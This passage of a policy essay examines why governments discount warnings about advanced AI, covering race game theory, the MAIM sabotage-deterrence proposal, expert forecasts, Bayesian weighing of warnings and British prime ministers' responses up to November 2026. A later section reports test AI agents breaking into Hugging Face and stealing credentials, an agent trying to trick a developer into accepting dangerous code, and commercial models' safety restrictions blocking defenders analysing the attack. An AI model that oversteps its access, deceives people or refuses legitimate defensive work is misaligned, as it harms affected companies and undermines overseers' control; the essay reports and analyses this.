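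Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the same point to treaties. If inspectors catch a violation quickly, the violator may have only about a 50% chance of winning the race that follows. Suppose winning is worth 2, keeping the agreement is worth 1, losing is worth nothing, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, slightly less than keeping the agreement. If slow detection raises the violator's chance of winning to 80%, cheating is worth 1.44, which is more than keeping the agreement.

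### How rivalry changes what a warning means

A warning that an AI system could escape human control also implies that the system would be extremely powerful. A leader preoccupied with a rival may conclude mainly that his country should get the system first.

In the game, this raises the prize along with the danger. Suppose a warning raises a leader's estimates from 5% and 10% to 15% and 20%, which should make restraint possible. If it also convinces him that the lead is worth 20 instead of 10, racing alone scores 20 − 15 = 5, and being left behind scores −35. Racing is again his best choice whatever the rival does, even though he fully believes the warning.

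"Superintelligence" seems to have changed meaning. The campaigners of October 2025 used it for something that governments should prohibit, but a year later Trump was using it for the prize in a race. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026, he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The warnings may not have caused his enthusiasm, since he had wanted American dominance in AI well before then.

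AI companies encourage this reading when they warn about both the dangers of AI and competition from China. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist told the White House that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and asked for less regulation. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have more recently asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models. The companies may be right about both dangers, but a president who hears both warnings from the same people can easily act only on the one that suits him.

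A warning about a specific harm at home, with obvious fixes, is harder to turn into a reason to race than a general claim about superhuman machines. When Bessent and Powell called in the bank chiefs over Mythos, for example, they wanted the banks to prepare their defences.

### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take rivalry as given and try to make it a source of restraint. Dan Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They point out that a state's superintelligence project endangers its rivals whether it fails or succeeds, because the state could either lose control of the system, which puts everyone at risk, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else.

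Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project, by secretly degrading a model's training, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking data centres. A government that expects this has much less to gain from pursuing the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They claim it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other which actions would bring which responses, to put data centres far from cities and to let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres.

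Suppose the threat of sabotage cut the expected gain in the game from 10 to 4. Even at risks of 5% and 10%, racing alone would then score −1. Holding back while a rival raced would score −9, compared with −10 for joining in. Restraint would therefore be the best choice whether or not the rival raced, even if neither side trusted the other. This calculation leaves out the possibility that sabotage starts a war.

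That possibility is the first objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, though they think deterrence is promising. They also doubt that sabotage could do more than delay AI. If states protected their projects well against cyberattack and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only credible threat left, which would make the arrangement dangerously unstable. Katzke and Futerman likewise fear that a government might order a limited strike, believing the war would stay limited.

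It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting the thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution. MAIM reduces the need for trust but makes errors of judgement more dangerous, because a president might have to decide in a hurry, on partial intelligence, whether a Chinese training run justified an attack.

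In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should build up its resilience and its ability to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. If defences can keep up, this strategy answers the claim that only the leader is safe. It does less to address loss of control over AI, which could harm a country however well it had prepared for its rivals.

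### Arms control, divided advisers and states outside the race

The history of arms control counts heavily against the idea that rivals cannot restrain each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish a whole class of land-based missiles, and they destroyed 2,692 of them while each side's inspectors watched. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Together, the two cases support the narrower claim that rivals need to be able to check each other's compliance.

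People who expect a race reply that inspectors can count missiles but not lines of code. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, as in past cases where verification worked. Such a clear separation looks doubtful in 2026, when the most capable models are commercial products. Smaller agreements are still possible. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That agreement did not require either side to give up a lead.

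Advisers focused on the same rival can also disagree about what to do. In 2026 Bessent and Rubio wanted to cut off China's access to advanced chips, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred lighter limits. Croucher (2026), in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*, describes their dispute as one between two visions of how to beat China. A defender of the rivalry view can therefore cite both camps as support. The disagreement between Sullivan and Sacks is harder for that view to explain. Rivalry made both want to win, but they drew opposite conclusions about how much attention to safety was compatible with winning.

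Trump's own choices fit the view even less well. He let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips in return for 25% of the proceeds, which a president sure that a Chinese lead would be decisive would be unlikely to do. Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit* describes a recurring gap between his pursuit of economic deals and his senior officials' positions. He may think the sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology, but it seems at least as likely that trade sometimes matters more to him than the race.

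States outside the race are perhaps the best test of this view, because they have no lead to protect. Britain has not passed its promised law on the most powerful models, although it has no realistic prospect of building superintelligence before the United States or China. The European Union is in much the same position, but it adopted binding rules in 2024. Rivalry between the superpowers can't explain why the EU acted and Britain didn't.

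One reply is that these governments face a weaker form of the same pressure. Semafor reports that Europe, which lacks leading AI companies, fears becoming dependent on the two superpowers. In *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*, the Fudan University researcher Jiang (2026) describes hearing similar worries from German experts in February. Another reply is that a small country's restraint would barely lower the chance of a catastrophe, so its leaders may not think it worthwhile. Both replies are reasonable, but they broaden the view from a fear of losing a decisive lead to almost any worry about competition.

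A more basic problem is that the view assumes leaders believe the warnings. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 did not mention the risk of losing control of superhuman systems. Dean Ball, who worked on it in the White House, told Time that most people in the administration thought the idea of AI rapidly improving itself was "overblown and unlikely to happen". Officials who think that would want to go fast even if China had no AI industry. To show that rivalry kept them from slowing down, one would need evidence that they took the danger seriously and would have slowed down if China had done the same.

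## The view that leaders are right to discount the warnings

The White House officials who thought self-improving AI "overblown" may have judged the evidence correctly. A leader can discount a warning, giving it less weight than its sender wants, without ignoring it. A government that acted fully on every warning it received could do little else. On this view, a leader who hears that AI might escape human control and then returns to dealing with the war may be showing good judgement.

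### Experts disagree and keep changing their minds

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists and people with strong records of prediction. About half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of the claims of imminent superintelligence made by the heads of AI laboratories.

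In April and May 2026, the panel made forecasts about a demanding kind of AGI, a system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Most of today's heads of government will have left office by then.

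Individual forecasters have also revised their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress. They moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly more. A minister who had requested emergency powers based on their early 2025 dates would have had to explain that winter why the dates had slipped.

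Still, disagreement among forecasters is a weak reason to discount the warnings. An 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 if it comes at all, imply roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039. Some of the forecasts also look too cautious. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person three to four hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open. The philosopher Dan Williams, interviewed by Mounk in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, sees "enormous uncertainty at almost every level", but expects a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in much less time.

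### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The fullest case for discounting the warnings is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. Factory owners gained little from electric power for almost forty years after Edison's first generating station, because they had to redesign their buildings and their work around it. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, discusses what could slow AI. Companies have to collect data on real failures before a product improves, and customers may not want to be test subjects. If change comes this slowly, leaders have time to see problems and correct them.

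Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control "speculative", by which they mean that research might show the risk of AI turning against its makers to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected uncertainty about the asteroid's course, which more measurements resolved. No observation made today could show that the risk of nuclear war is zero. They also expect ordinary caution to catch dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a power station.

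People who hold this view also distrust the probabilities in the warnings. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to an insurer's record of car accidents, or a model for calculating the odds as a poker player can, and estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. People who hold this view therefore regard Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for human extinction as only a personal judgement.

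Acting on a false warning also does harm. Licences and limits on who may build powerful models would leave fewer companies in the market, and if thousands of products depended on one model, a single flaw in it would expose them all. A government could end up entrenching a monopoly to prevent an AI takeover that would never have happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with past technologies is the most doubtful part of this view. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. Slow adoption is also weak evidence about misuse. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor conceded, in AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. The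 legal review journal Jotwell adds that their argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

### What the messengers gain

A company head who says that a product could end humanity is also saying that it is astonishingly powerful, so the same progress that could frighten ministers could also impress investors. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that over one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its AI agents were speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of that acceleration.

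The remedy a company proposes may also serve its own interests. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that Amodei accompanies his "apocalyptic warnings" with a request that the companies be allowed to police themselves and be exempted from antitrust law so that they can slow down together (Khan, in *Slippery slop*). She compares this with Meta's self-governance schemes, which seemed to her designed to keep regulators away. A slowdown agreed among the leading firms might also preserve their lead over everyone else. But Khan therefore wants more government action, including mandatory testing, independent supervision and the use of existing liability law against executives.

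Some of the warnings do go against the messenger's interests. Pachocki asked for mandatory rules, which would bind OpenAI. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI act as people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, the employees also admitted in their July 2026 letter that nobody could easily predict how much automated research would speed up progress, which would be an unusual admission in a sales pitch. A leader might reasonably give these warnings more weight than a chief executive's speech, while remembering that a slowdown imposed on everybody hurts each company less than slowing down alone.

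### Harms that are already here

Wars kill people now, and a leader's decisions this week can change how many. Wars also use up supplies that a government cannot quickly replace. In May 2026 the United States paused a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan because of concern about its munitions stocks during the conflict with Iran (X-Risk Daily, 2026). A president might accept that AI could eventually do more harm than the war and still be right to spend the next hour on the war, if that hour would save lives and an hour on AI would probably achieve nothing for years. This argument is good when applied to a president's time but much weaker when applied to budgets and staff, since a government at war can still pay other people to test AI models.

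Other critics compare extinction with AI's lesser harms. Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* calls the talk of extinction "a kind of grandiose distraction" from scenarios that would be terrible without killing everyone. In *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer likewise suggests that the risks in the headlines may not be the ones worth worrying about. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal technology, job losses, surveillance, inequality and the concentration of power matter far more than a machine takeover.

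It is unclear whether the bigger fear crowds out these smaller ones. Burnham's £500 million, which followed AISI's letter, also pays for cyber defences, so in that case a warning about advanced AI seems to have brought in money for nearer dangers. These critics also don't want leaders to relax. Talking Points Memo compares the present arrangement to handing the atomic bomb project to private companies, with a trillion-dollar prize and no safety rules. Two weeks before he questioned the headlines, Bremmer said he was "increasingly convinced" that the people asking Washington to slow AI down were right (Bremmer (2026), in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat*).

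### How far a warning should move a leader

An example with invented figures shows how discounting a warning can be careful rather than lazy. Suppose a leader thinks a danger has a 5% chance of being real. A source gives warnings in 90% of cases where such a danger is real and in 30% of cases where it isn't.

In 10,000 situations of this kind, 500 dangers are real, and the source warns about 450 of them. It also warns about 2,850 of the 9,500 false ones. Only 450 of its 3,300 warnings are right, so one warning raises the probability that a danger is real from 5% to about 14%. If a second, independent source has the same record, both sources warn about 405 of the real dangers and 855 of the false ones, so a warning from both raises the probability to about 32%. Each warning triples the odds, from 1:19 to 3:19 and then 9:19, because each source is three times as likely to warn when the danger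 is real (90%) as when it is false (30%).

If acting would avert a loss of 100, the expected benefit is 100 times the probability of that loss. A measure costing 5 is then worth taking if the probability is above 5%, and a measure costing 30 only if it is above 30%.

| What the leader has heard | Probability | Measure costing 5 | Measure costing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | Breaks even | No |
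| One warning | 14% | Yes | No |
| Two independent warnings | 32% | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| Two warnings from the same data | 14–16% | Yes | No |

After one warning, the cheap measure returns nearly three times its cost, while the expensive one would return less than half. That favours taking cheap steps first, especially those that also help the leader find out whether the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the arithmetic, since they think no one can supply a figure like the 5%. But they recommend similar first steps, which they call "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

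The bottom row of the table matters because many warnings about AI start in the same few laboratories. If two advisers have read the same company's test results and those results are misleading, both have been misled, and the second is almost as likely to repeat the warning as if it were true. If the second warning follows the first in 95% of true cases and 80% of false ones, it raises the probability that the warning is true only from 14% to 16%. A letter signed by a thousand people who have seen the same internal results is therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent warnings, though it is stronger than a single warning if some signatories have also seen other evidence.

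A messenger's interests also matter because they affect the rate of false alarms. If a company gains from alarm and warns in 60% of cases where there is no real danger, its warning raises the leader's estimate of the probability of danger only from 5% to about 7%. A single warning from a tester who warns in just 10% of those cases raises it to 32%.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

A country can rebuild after a recession but not after human extinction, and perhaps not after losing control of its most powerful AI systems. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the measure costing 30 is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 3%. The leader in the example already put the probability that high before hearing any warning.

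Narayanan and Kapoor reply that some people put an almost unlimited value on avoiding extinction, and that calculations with infinities tend to produce absurd results. They also doubt that anyone knows whether restrictions would reduce the danger, because restrictions could deprive defenders of the tools they need. The second objection is stronger, because the case for restrictions doesn't depend on an infinite loss. A loss only ten times larger is enough to change the decision, provided that the restrictions work.

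Delay can also remove options. If the possible loss is 300 and there has been one warning, immediately taking the measure that costs 30 has an expected net benefit of about 11. The leader could wait and act only if a second source also warns, which will happen about 38% of the time. If the measure is still fully effective by then, waiting is better, with an expected net benefit of about 25. If the delay halves the measure's effect, the expected net benefit of waiting falls to about 7, so acting on the first warning is better.

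Whether AI policy is like this is a matter of judgement. A government can probably require incident reports at any time, but it may not be able to recall a model that anyone can download. According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, a recent RAND paper advises Washington to spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. RAND is concerned with American advantage, but the reasoning applies to safety too.

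The third reply is that not everyone who gives these warnings has a product to sell. X-Risk Daily relays a report that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, has run 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Government testers have less commercial interest than the companies, and their own tests add evidence, whereas a minister quoting a company's blog post adds almost none. They aren't perfectly independent, but a leader who discounts warnings from Altman and Amodei should discount those from AISI much less.

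### What the incidents of July to September 2026 changed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into real computer systems. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 recorded actions over roughly four and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) that the agents stole internal credentials, but that Hugging Face found no sign they had tampered with its public models.

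Other companies then reported their own incidents. According to Newstex's *From simulation to reality*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 reportedly tried to trick an outside developer into accepting dangerous code. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for, and OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July (Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*).

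These incidents weaken one part of the normal-technology argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to catch bad behaviour in low-stakes trials, before anyone gave a system real power. In the Hugging Face incident, the trial itself harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

The intrusion gave more support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of defence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with spotting it. Axios reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety restrictions blocked the work, so they switched to GLM, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that such restrictions would hamper defenders.

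Sceptics blame the companies more than the models. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security firm Recorded Future, makes that argument in its title, although the firm sells protection against such threats and so has an interest in how people interpret them. Dubach distinguishes what the models did from what the system around them allowed, and says that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI".

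That distinction affects how much the incidents should change a leader's view of the risks. The incidents confirm the warnings that AI agents can leave a test environment and attack real systems, and they support Pachocki's claim that monitoring is inadequate. They do not show whether a system would resist a determined effort to shut it down, whether AI can build better successors without people, or whether any of this could lead to extinction, and they provide no evidence about biological weapons.

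Suppose such an incident is twice as likely if AI is becoming uncontrollable as it is if companies have merely been careless with their tests. One incident would then raise the leader's estimate in the example from 14% to 24%. That considerably strengthens the case for cheap measures but falls short of the 30% needed for the expensive one. If the companies had all made similar mistakes in setting up their tests, several incidents in one summer would not each double the odds.

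### Signs that discounting is reasonable or mistaken

The absence of a catastrophe will prove little, since a danger with a 14% chance fails to happen about six times in seven. Predictions with dates are more useful. Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents, for example, covers the period up to September 2027. If independent testers have found nothing close to it by then, leaders will have good reason to discount his next warning more heavily. Discounting would also look more reasonable if the intrusions stopped once companies had built proper barriers around their tests. If agents kept getting past well-built barriers, carelessness would be a much weaker explanation for the intrusions.

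In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls for better evidence about recursive self-improvement. Companies already say that AI is speeding up their research, so the useful evidence would be a finding by government testers, using their own access and measurements, that recursive self-improvement had begun.

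Leaders' spending is another test of whether they have weighed the warnings. A leader who has done so and put the danger at 5% or 10% should refuse a costly ban but readily pay for testers, incident reporting and better defences. Washington's budget for its AI testing centre is too small to meet that standard. A leader who won't fund even the cheap measures must either think the danger far less likely than the median forecaster's timelines would suggest or have never weighed it.

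## Did warnings change what British prime ministers did?

Britain has funded the low-cost measures that would be justified even after carefully discounting the warnings. Its three prime ministers since 2023 all heard warnings about advanced AI, often from the same people, and all kept a government institute that tests it. None has passed a law on how companies build the most powerful models. Because the state and the institute stayed much the same, comparing the three can show something about how leaders respond, though the evidence about AI and the crises they faced also changed.

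### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April the government announced a £100 million taskforce on such models, which later became the AI Security Institute. In May Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis at 10 Downing Street, days before all three signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them saying that the speed of progress surprised even them and that they expected it to greatly affect employment, security and the work of the state. The article traces the institute to that meeting. The company heads may have given Sunak a reason to do more, but the government had started the work before he met them.

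In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, UK ministers said they wanted the institute to keep them from being "caught off guard" by progress in AI. They argued that only governments could test for some dangers, because the tests need very sensitive security knowledge.

Sunak announced the institute at the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that encouraged companies to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities (BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023)). Leading companies agreed to give governments deeper access to their models for testing, and Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair a scientific report. China did not attend the second day. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK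 summit tip the balance* adds that the summit did not aim to set binding rules, because Sunak wanted to understand AI fully before regulating it.

The summit opened less than four weeks after Hamas's attack on Israel started the war in Gaza. Sunak did not postpone it, but he had announced it in June and only had to go ahead with an existing plan. Britain was also not fighting in Gaza. The case suggests that a fixed date can keep an issue on the agenda during a later crisis. It is weak evidence of whether Sunak would have called a summit on AI in the middle of October.

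### Starmer's turn to growth and security

Keir Starmer took office in July 2024 after Labour had promised a law on frontier AI. In January 2025 his government published a plan to use AI for economic growth. In February Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

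Days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute. "In the UK, we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," he said (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In the same speech he said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. The institute would not study bias or free speech, and it gained a team to study criminal misuse. DSIT's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy.

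The institute's new name is weak evidence that Starmer had stopped believing the warnings. *The AI Security era has begun*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, described the change mainly as an attempt to please Donald Trump. But it also argued that dropping questions of bias let the institute concentrate on catastrophic risks, and it quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that control of "AGI-like systems" was still a concern.

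The lack of a law on AI testing is better evidence of how far the government's response went. That same month, Kyle told *The Times* that the government would make companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory, and that he was confident Trump would not object. Starmer left office in July 2026 without passing a law to do this.

Keir Starmer must have had warnings. In August 2025 AISI's Jade Leung began reporting directly to him as his AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). In December more than 100 parliamentarians called for tighter rules. The technology department replied that existing regulators already covered AI and could keep up with it (City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*). AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI that month, but the UK government stressed that the report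 was not meant to recommend policy. Receiving evidence without recommendations made it easier for ministers not to make a decision.

Starmer's ministers moved faster on cyberattacks. In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially more capable of cyber offence than any model it had tested before. Ministers wrote to businesses the same month, and techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) connects the letter with that finding. This fits the narrower form of the attention view, which holds that departments respond to the harms they already handle while other harms wait. The refusal in Paris fits the rivalry view at least as well as the attention view, if Starmer mainly wanted to stay close to Washington. Ministers would also have had no reason to hurry if they really believed that existing regulators could cope.

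### Burnham before the letter

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities with a more dangerous world. AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him at first, according to a *Financial Times* article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026).

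Burnham did give AI some attention before the winter. He gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, and claimed in September that this had "lifted the level of the conversation" within government (LBC). By 23 September he had also promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 year and to seek one set of global principles and standards. He also announced a partnership with the United States to defend critical infrastructure with AI, according to a Lithuanian news report (Diena.lt, *Andy Burnhamas*). So Burnham had begun to change course at least two months before AISI wrote to him.

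### Five days in November

On the evening of Thursday 26 November, a cyberattack started taking online services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which handles state pensions and benefits. On Saturday Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do. AISI's letter is dated Sunday. On Monday Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and his office published the letter that afternoon.

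The main conclusion of the four-page letter from the AI Security Institute's directors was that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors believed this but said they "remain highly uncertain". They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times).

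Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine, gives a fuller account of the evidence. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Each day, the average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a new model developed without people. The directors thought using AI to build AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

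They argued that even partial automation of AI research is dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and an error that slips through could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their best models internally for months before release, so a government may learn what those models can do only after a long delay.

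The letter also gives reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures are companies' assessments of themselves. OpenAI's later figures show uneven progress. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March, but managed only 25% when writing software for running models (TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*).

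The letter therefore partly repeated what Burnham had already heard from the companies. In AISI's own tests, the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, then in under five months by February 2026, and improvement has been faster since (ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). But those tests measure hacking, so they can't show whether AI is close to building its successors.

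### What Burnham announced and what he had already planned

At the Liaison Committee, Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wants the G20 to adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027.

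10 Downing Street presented these plans together with money and cyber measures, although some of the package was older than the letter.

| Area | Already under way | Apparently new on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | AI minister attends | AI committee, chaired by Burnham |
| G20 | Promise to seek global principles | Four guardrails and the Manchester Compact |
| Standards | AISI tests models that companies share | AISI to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and to help other countries test models |
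| Money | £200 million from the last Spending Review and £500 million from the Budget | None |
| Cyber law | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025 | Amendment promising a review of whether its rules should cover government services |
| Cyber defence | National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December | Investigation of the attack, a review at the DWP and a rapid review of every department |

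Downing Street was already referring to the Budget in the past tense the day after the date on the letter, so the letter can't have produced the £500 million. Earlier briefings from AISI might have helped, though. A cyber plan due nine days later must also have been well advanced.

Most of the new measures required little of Burnham. The committee will take up his time, and a failed compact would embarrass him, but nothing he announced would make a company share a model with AISI or slow its training. The draft standards will be voluntary and will cover monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

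### Why the causes are hard to separate

The attack and the letter involved different dangers. Burnham told MPs that the "speed and nature of the activity" pointed to attackers who used AI tools (LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*), which is a harm done by people. The letter was mainly about companies losing the ability to oversee their own systems, and the attack provided no evidence of that.

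Even AI's role in the attack is uncertain. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against treating the government's assessment as a finished forensic finding. The National Cyber Security Centre had reported a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said these attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked.

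The attack almost certainly prompted the reviews of cyber defences and the amendment to the bill. The guardrails on human control and openness seem more likely to have come from the letter. The Cabinet committee could have come from either. Tom Ough wrote on the website UnHerd that it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, while Politico's Andrew McDonald thought that Downing Street felt it needed to show it was in control of the issue.

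Britain was also about to begin its G20 year, so Burnham needed proposals for it whatever AISI wrote. On the Monday of his evidence, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety (WSOC-TV (2026)). If Amodei mentioned this on the Saturday call, it may have impressed Burnham more than another warning would have, because the company gives something up by delaying.

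On the attention view, prime ministers neglect AI until a visible harm makes it a priority, and then act quickly. Burnham's actions that autumn fit this fairly well, except that he made his G20 promise in September, before the attack. If the view is right, his interest will also fade when another crisis arrives.

If the rivalry view is right, a country with no lead to protect will talk freely about the danger but avoid restraining companies on its own. Burnham sought a global agreement and announced no national law on frontier models, which fits this view. But he also called for guardrails that Trump had publicly dismissed, whereas Starmer had sided with Washington in Paris. Britain was no closer to leading the race under Starmer, so rivalry alone can't explain why the two men differed.

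If Burnham was discounting the warnings sensibly, he should have added cheap measures as the evidence grew and put off costly ones, which is roughly what he did. His language is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because he relied on a letter whose writers were highly uncertain when he told MPs that the world was at a "tipping point".

All three explanations therefore predict much of what happened, and the possible causes arrived within five days. Comparing Burnham with Starmer only partly helps to separate them, because Burnham also had stronger evidence, more cyberattacks and a summit to prepare. Dated government papers would help by showing when officials drafted plans for the Cabinet committee. Plans drafted before 26 November would rule out the attack as the committee's cause, and plans drafted before AISI first briefed Burnham on the trend would also rule out the letter's argument.

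Later behaviour could also help to separate the explanations. A committee that kept meeting through a war, or through a year with few cyberattacks, would count against the attention view. If Washington rejected the compact and Burnham then legislated at home, rivalry would look less important. If AISI's evidence grew much stronger and he still put off any binding rule, his delay would be hard to explain as careful discounting.

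### AISI's powers and Britain's leverage

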